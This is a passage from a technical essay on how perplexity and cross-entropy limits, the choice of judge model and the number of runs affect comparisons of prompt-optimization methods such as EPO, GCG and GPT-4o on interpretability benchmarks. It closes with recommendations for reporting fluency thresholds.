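| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 6.78 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 |

A prompt with a perplexity of 112, which begins "The reason why Dadaab was created initially", brings the layer 7 neuron to 1.98. This prompt is only slightly over the stricter limit and reads about as well as the one at 0.22. Under the stricter limit, which excludes it, the neuron hardly seems to respond to fluent text. The results for the layer 12 and layer 17 neurons barely change between the two limits.

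Different cut-offs sometimes suggest the same interpretation. For the layer 27 neuron, one prompt contains "I think Jace is the best m" at a perplexity of 29, and another contains "ALL predict JLO being the first m" at 1,204. In both, someone ranks a person, and a stray "m" follows. A pattern that appears at such different levels of fluency is less likely to result from the choice of judge.

### Luck can look like a judge's effect

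The sixty runs on the "example" neuron used the same judge, weights and model, but their best activations ranged from 0 to 8.6 for prompts below 5 nats and from 2.4 to 10.2 for all prompts. A researcher who ran the search once could therefore conclude that the neuron has no fluent trigger, when another run would have found a strong one.

If each judge is tested with only one run, the results could differ by chance. Suppose 30% of runs find a strong fluent prompt. A single run would then miss it 70% of the time, but eight runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time. A fair comparison would use many runs per judge and the same starting prompts for each.

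The cross-entropy limit can also determine whether the search beats the best passages in a corpus. For random directions inside Pythia-12B, the search beat the best Pile passages with no limit, but fell slightly behind them with a limit of 6 nats. To put directions on a common scale, Thompson and colleagues measured alignment in standard deviations of the results for 1,024 random prompts. When they accepted prompts up to three standard deviations below the best, the most fluent ones had about the same spread of cross-entropies as ordinary Pile text.

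For the "example" neuron, the search still found stronger text than the corpus contained at 4 nats. The two results are compatible, since the targets differ and the neuron's result draws on sixty runs. But a general claim that search finds stronger text than a corpus contains needs to state a fluency limit.

### What a range of 3 to 9 nats keeps

Counting only prompts between 3 and 9 nats, EPO beat GPT-4o on 97% of the SAE latents in *ContextBench* and beat the best corpus examples on about 95%. EPO-Inpainting, in which LLaDA fills gaps, beat plain EPO on 60% of latents (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%). EPO-Assist, in which GPT-4o rewrites prompts, beat plain EPO on 57%, but its interval of 47% to 66% includes 50%, so that lead could be chance.

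The range removes very different shares of each method's output. The table gives these shares, calculated from the published counts, and the average strength before and after filtering. For latents, strength is the activation divided by the activation of the best corpus example. For stories, it is the increase in logit difference between the desired word and the original word.

| Source of text | Latents: share kept | Latents: mean strength, all → kept | Stories: share kept | Stories: mean gain, all → kept |
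|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 90% | 3.33 → 3.11 | 40% | 2.40 → 1.80 |
| EPO-Assist | 86% | 3.54 → 3.56 | 76% | 1.74 → 1.65 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 86% | 3.81 → 3.79 | | |
| GCG | 41% | 2.18 → 2.11 | 0% | |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0.68 → 0.45 | 95% | 2.39 → 2.41 |
| Corpus examples | 79% | 0.80 → 0.85 | | |
| People | | | 100% | 1.78 → 1.78 |

Keeping only prompts with a cross-entropy of 3 to 9 nats left GPT-4o with none for 27 of the 102 latents. The counts don't separate rejected prompts below 3 nats from those above 9, but most were probably too predictable. GPT-4o was told to write fluent, complete sentences that reuse the themes and wording of the corpus examples, and such text tends to have low cross-entropy. Some may have been too improbable, since a few latents respond to things like emojis or unusual punctuation.

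If most of GPT-4o's rejected prompts did fall below 3 nats, the fluency filter was discarding fluent text. Its lower limit is meant to catch repetition, but it also rejects plain, predictable prose. The filter also seems to have removed GPT-4o's stronger prompts. If the published means are simple averages over prompts, the rejected prompts averaged about 0.85 and those that passed averaged about 0.45. The 97% win rate therefore compares EPO with the weaker part of GPT-4o's output.

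EPO would very likely still have beaten GPT-4o without the filter, because its average strength over all prompts was 3.33, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o. The filter has a larger effect on how GPT-4o compares with the corpus. Before filtering, GPT-4o's prompts averaged 0.68 and the corpus examples 0.80. After filtering, the corpus examples were almost twice as strong as GPT-4o's prompts. Using only the filter's upper limit, and counting repeated phrases to catch repetition, would be fairer to GPT-4o.

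The range is meant to roughly match human writing, but it rejected a fifth of the corpus examples. These passages were chosen because they strongly activate a latent, so they are not typical of the corpus, and many may be lists or code. Thompson and colleagues instead exempted corpus passages from their limit. Both choices are defensible. Applying the limit to everything compares methods at the same predictability, while exempting the corpus compares optimized prompts with the best real text available.

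The strength scale also has a problem. It divides by the best corpus example, so no corpus passage should score above 1, but one scores 35.4. The divisor must therefore be wrong for at least one latent, and the same error may explain the 31.6 for GPT-4o's strongest prompt. Win rates avoid this problem because they compare methods on the same latent, using the same divisor.

### Stories reverse the pattern

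On the story task, nearly all of GPT-4o's sentences fell within the range, but fewer than half of EPO's did. Cross-entropy on this task rose from GPT-4o to EPO-Assist to EPO to GCG, so most of EPO's rejected sentences were presumably above 9 nats, too high to count as fluent.

Filtering also affects which method has the higher average gain. Over all outputs, EPO's mean gain of 2.40 was practically equal to GPT-4o's 2.39. After filtering, EPO's mean fell to 1.80 and GPT-4o's rose slightly to 2.41, though the confidence intervals overlap.

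GPT-4o also won on 87.5% of stories when Graham and colleagues compared each method's best sentence in the range. Part of this is simply that GPT-4o had more attempts. The filter left it 2,639 sentences and EPO 374, or about 39 and 6 per story. If every sentence had the same chance of being the best, GPT-4o would win

$$\frac{2639}{2639 + 374} \approx 88\%$$

of the time. With the unfiltered counts of 2,765 and 940, it would win 75%. Sentences from the same run resemble one another, so this is only a rough guide, but the published win rate is no higher than the difference in numbers would produce. The same calculation for the latents gives EPO 74% against GPT-4o, far below the actual 97%, so EPO's lead there is real.

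On stories, GPT-4o also had the advantage of being told which word the model should predict, whereas in EPO-Assist it rewrote EPO's sentences without knowing the word.

A sentence can also pass a fluency test but change the model's prediction for an uninteresting reason. In one story, the search added "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm, and the predicted word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories and found that EPO and GCG each inserted the desired word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist in two. They expect the cross-entropy range to deter some of these shortcuts, but a relevant word is often predictable in its story and so can stay within the range. They also suggest banning the target word, which addresses the problem directly.

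### Which model computed the scores

Graham and colleagues do not name the model that computed the scores for the 3-to-9 range. If it was the studied model, which also guides the search, EPO had already selected its prompts for low scores under the same model later used to filter them, and the 90% share probably overstates their fluency. GPT-4o's prompts were not selected this way. If a different model computed the scores, the 90% share would be much better evidence that EPO's prompts are ordinary text.

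The limits depend on the judge too, since a stronger model would score more good prose below 3 nats. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the judge and that cross-entropy promotes generic sentences. Rescoring all the outputs with two or three named models would show whether the win rates change.

### Judges that rewrite

EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting use a second model to propose text that is likely under that model, then use EPO's usual objective to select which text to keep. This brings in the second model's standard of natural text without adding another score.

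In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current prompts ranked by activation. It is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, include at least one close imitation of the top prompt, and vary the new prompts to cover different guesses about the trigger. The language must be natural even if the scenario is unrealistic. The program trims or pads the new prompts to the right length. GPT-4o intervenes only about three times during the 150 steps of a search on a latent.

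LLaDA intervenes about ten times. Besides the most active quarter of the tokens, the program freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. On average this leaves

$$0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 56\%$$

of the tokens for LLaDA to rewrite, or about 20 in a prompt of 36. Because LLaDA uses the words on both sides of a gap, it can choose a word that leads smoothly into a frozen token.

Because the most active quarter of tokens is frozen, LLaDA can rewrite the text around a strange trigger word but cannot replace the word while it stays in that quarter. This protects activation and suits a researcher who wants to see the trigger in a plausible context, but it does not make the trigger itself more natural.

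Proposals can change both how the prompts read and what a researcher concludes about a latent. Corpus examples suggested that one latent in *ContextBench* responded mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent mostly responded to the number "1", but its automatic description was misleading. GPT-4o working alone received that description and followed it. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o sees only the search's own prompts, so an incorrect description cannot mislead it in this way.

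### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini

Graham and colleagues also ran EPO-Assist on stories with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o. The mean cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38 nats. The mean gain in logit difference fell from 2.18 to 1.71, a small drop compared with standard deviations of about 3. Yet within the range of 3 to 9 nats, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the comparisons.

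On inspection, GPT-4o-mini had mainly made the sentences fluent, while GPT-4o had also kept them close to what EPO had found. That closeness preserved more of the effect, but it left many sentences near or above 9 nats. The winner therefore depends on the limit. If the cross-entropies follow bell curves with the published standard deviations of 2.23 and 1.22 nats, different upper limits would keep these shares:

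| Range (nats) | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 25% | 88% |
| 3 to 9 | 59% | 97% |
| 3 to 12 | 94% | 97% |

These are estimates, and the curves fit only loosely, since the main results put the share for EPO-Assist at 76%. But raising the limit to 12 nats would remove most of GPT-4o-mini's advantage in numbers, and GPT-4o might then come out ahead because of its larger average gain. Lowering the limit to 7 nats would favor GPT-4o-mini even more.

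### What a fluency penalty costs

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues searched for prompts that make a chat model, Vicuna-7B, respond as it does to a known prompt $p^*$. They measured the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\ln P(x \mid p^*) - \ln P(x \mid p)\right],$$

which is the average drop in the log-probability of the model's original responses $x$ when the new prompt $p$ replaces the known one. Zero is a perfect match. They estimated it from 100 responses to each known prompt, and their objective with the fluency penalty amounts to minimizing

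$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid p) - \gamma \ln P(p).$$

The published formula has a plus sign before $\gamma$, which would reward improbable prompts, but according to the accompanying explanation, a larger $\gamma$ should favor natural ones.

With $\gamma = 0.05$, the penalty removed some strange tokens but usually led to a poorer match. Single examples can mislead, because each search began from a randomly chosen GPT-4 suggestion, and some were much better than others. But for a prompt about answering a customer who had received the wrong item, both searches began from the same suggestion, with a divergence of 8.6. The plain search reduced the divergence to 0.9, and the penalized search reduced it only to 1.7. The penalized prompt was still unreadable, with strings such as "pagelip" and "unosObj Pala".

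The strange tokens in optimized prompts seem to contribute to the match. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the model's responses generally changed more for optimized prompts than for natural ones. A fluency judge that removes strange tokens often removes tokens the prompt needs.

Melamed and colleagues banned roughly 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens because they did not occur in a collection of English text. This removed the special characters without a significant loss, and the resulting prompts matched better than the penalized ones in 70% of cases. They were no easier to read, because a list of allowed tokens doesn't account for how the tokens fit together. But a researcher who only wants to remove foreign characters and symbols doesn't need a perplexity score.

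GPT-4's suggestions, at the other extreme, are ordinary English sentences, and the plain search beat them in 92% of cases. Someone who accepted only readable prompts would overestimate how hard the model's behavior is to reproduce.

### What to report with an optimized prompt

Every perplexity figure should come with the name of the model that computed it, its tokenizer, the length of the prompt and any text placed before the prompt.

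A paper that filters prompts by fluency should report its thresholds and how they were chosen, for example from the same judge's scores on corpus text of the same length. It should also report how many prompts were rejected for scoring too low and how many for scoring too high. For the GPT-4o prompts in *ContextBench*, these counts would show whether the filter mostly removed gibberish or good prose.

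The most useful thing to report is the whole frontier, including prompts the researcher would prefer to leave out, because readers can then apply their own fluency limits. With several runs per feature, the report can also give the spread of the best activation at a few limits. An adequate description might read, "Best activation below 4, 5 and 6 nats per token over 20 runs of 12 tokens, with no preceding text, scored by Pythia-12B and rescored by a model from another developer."
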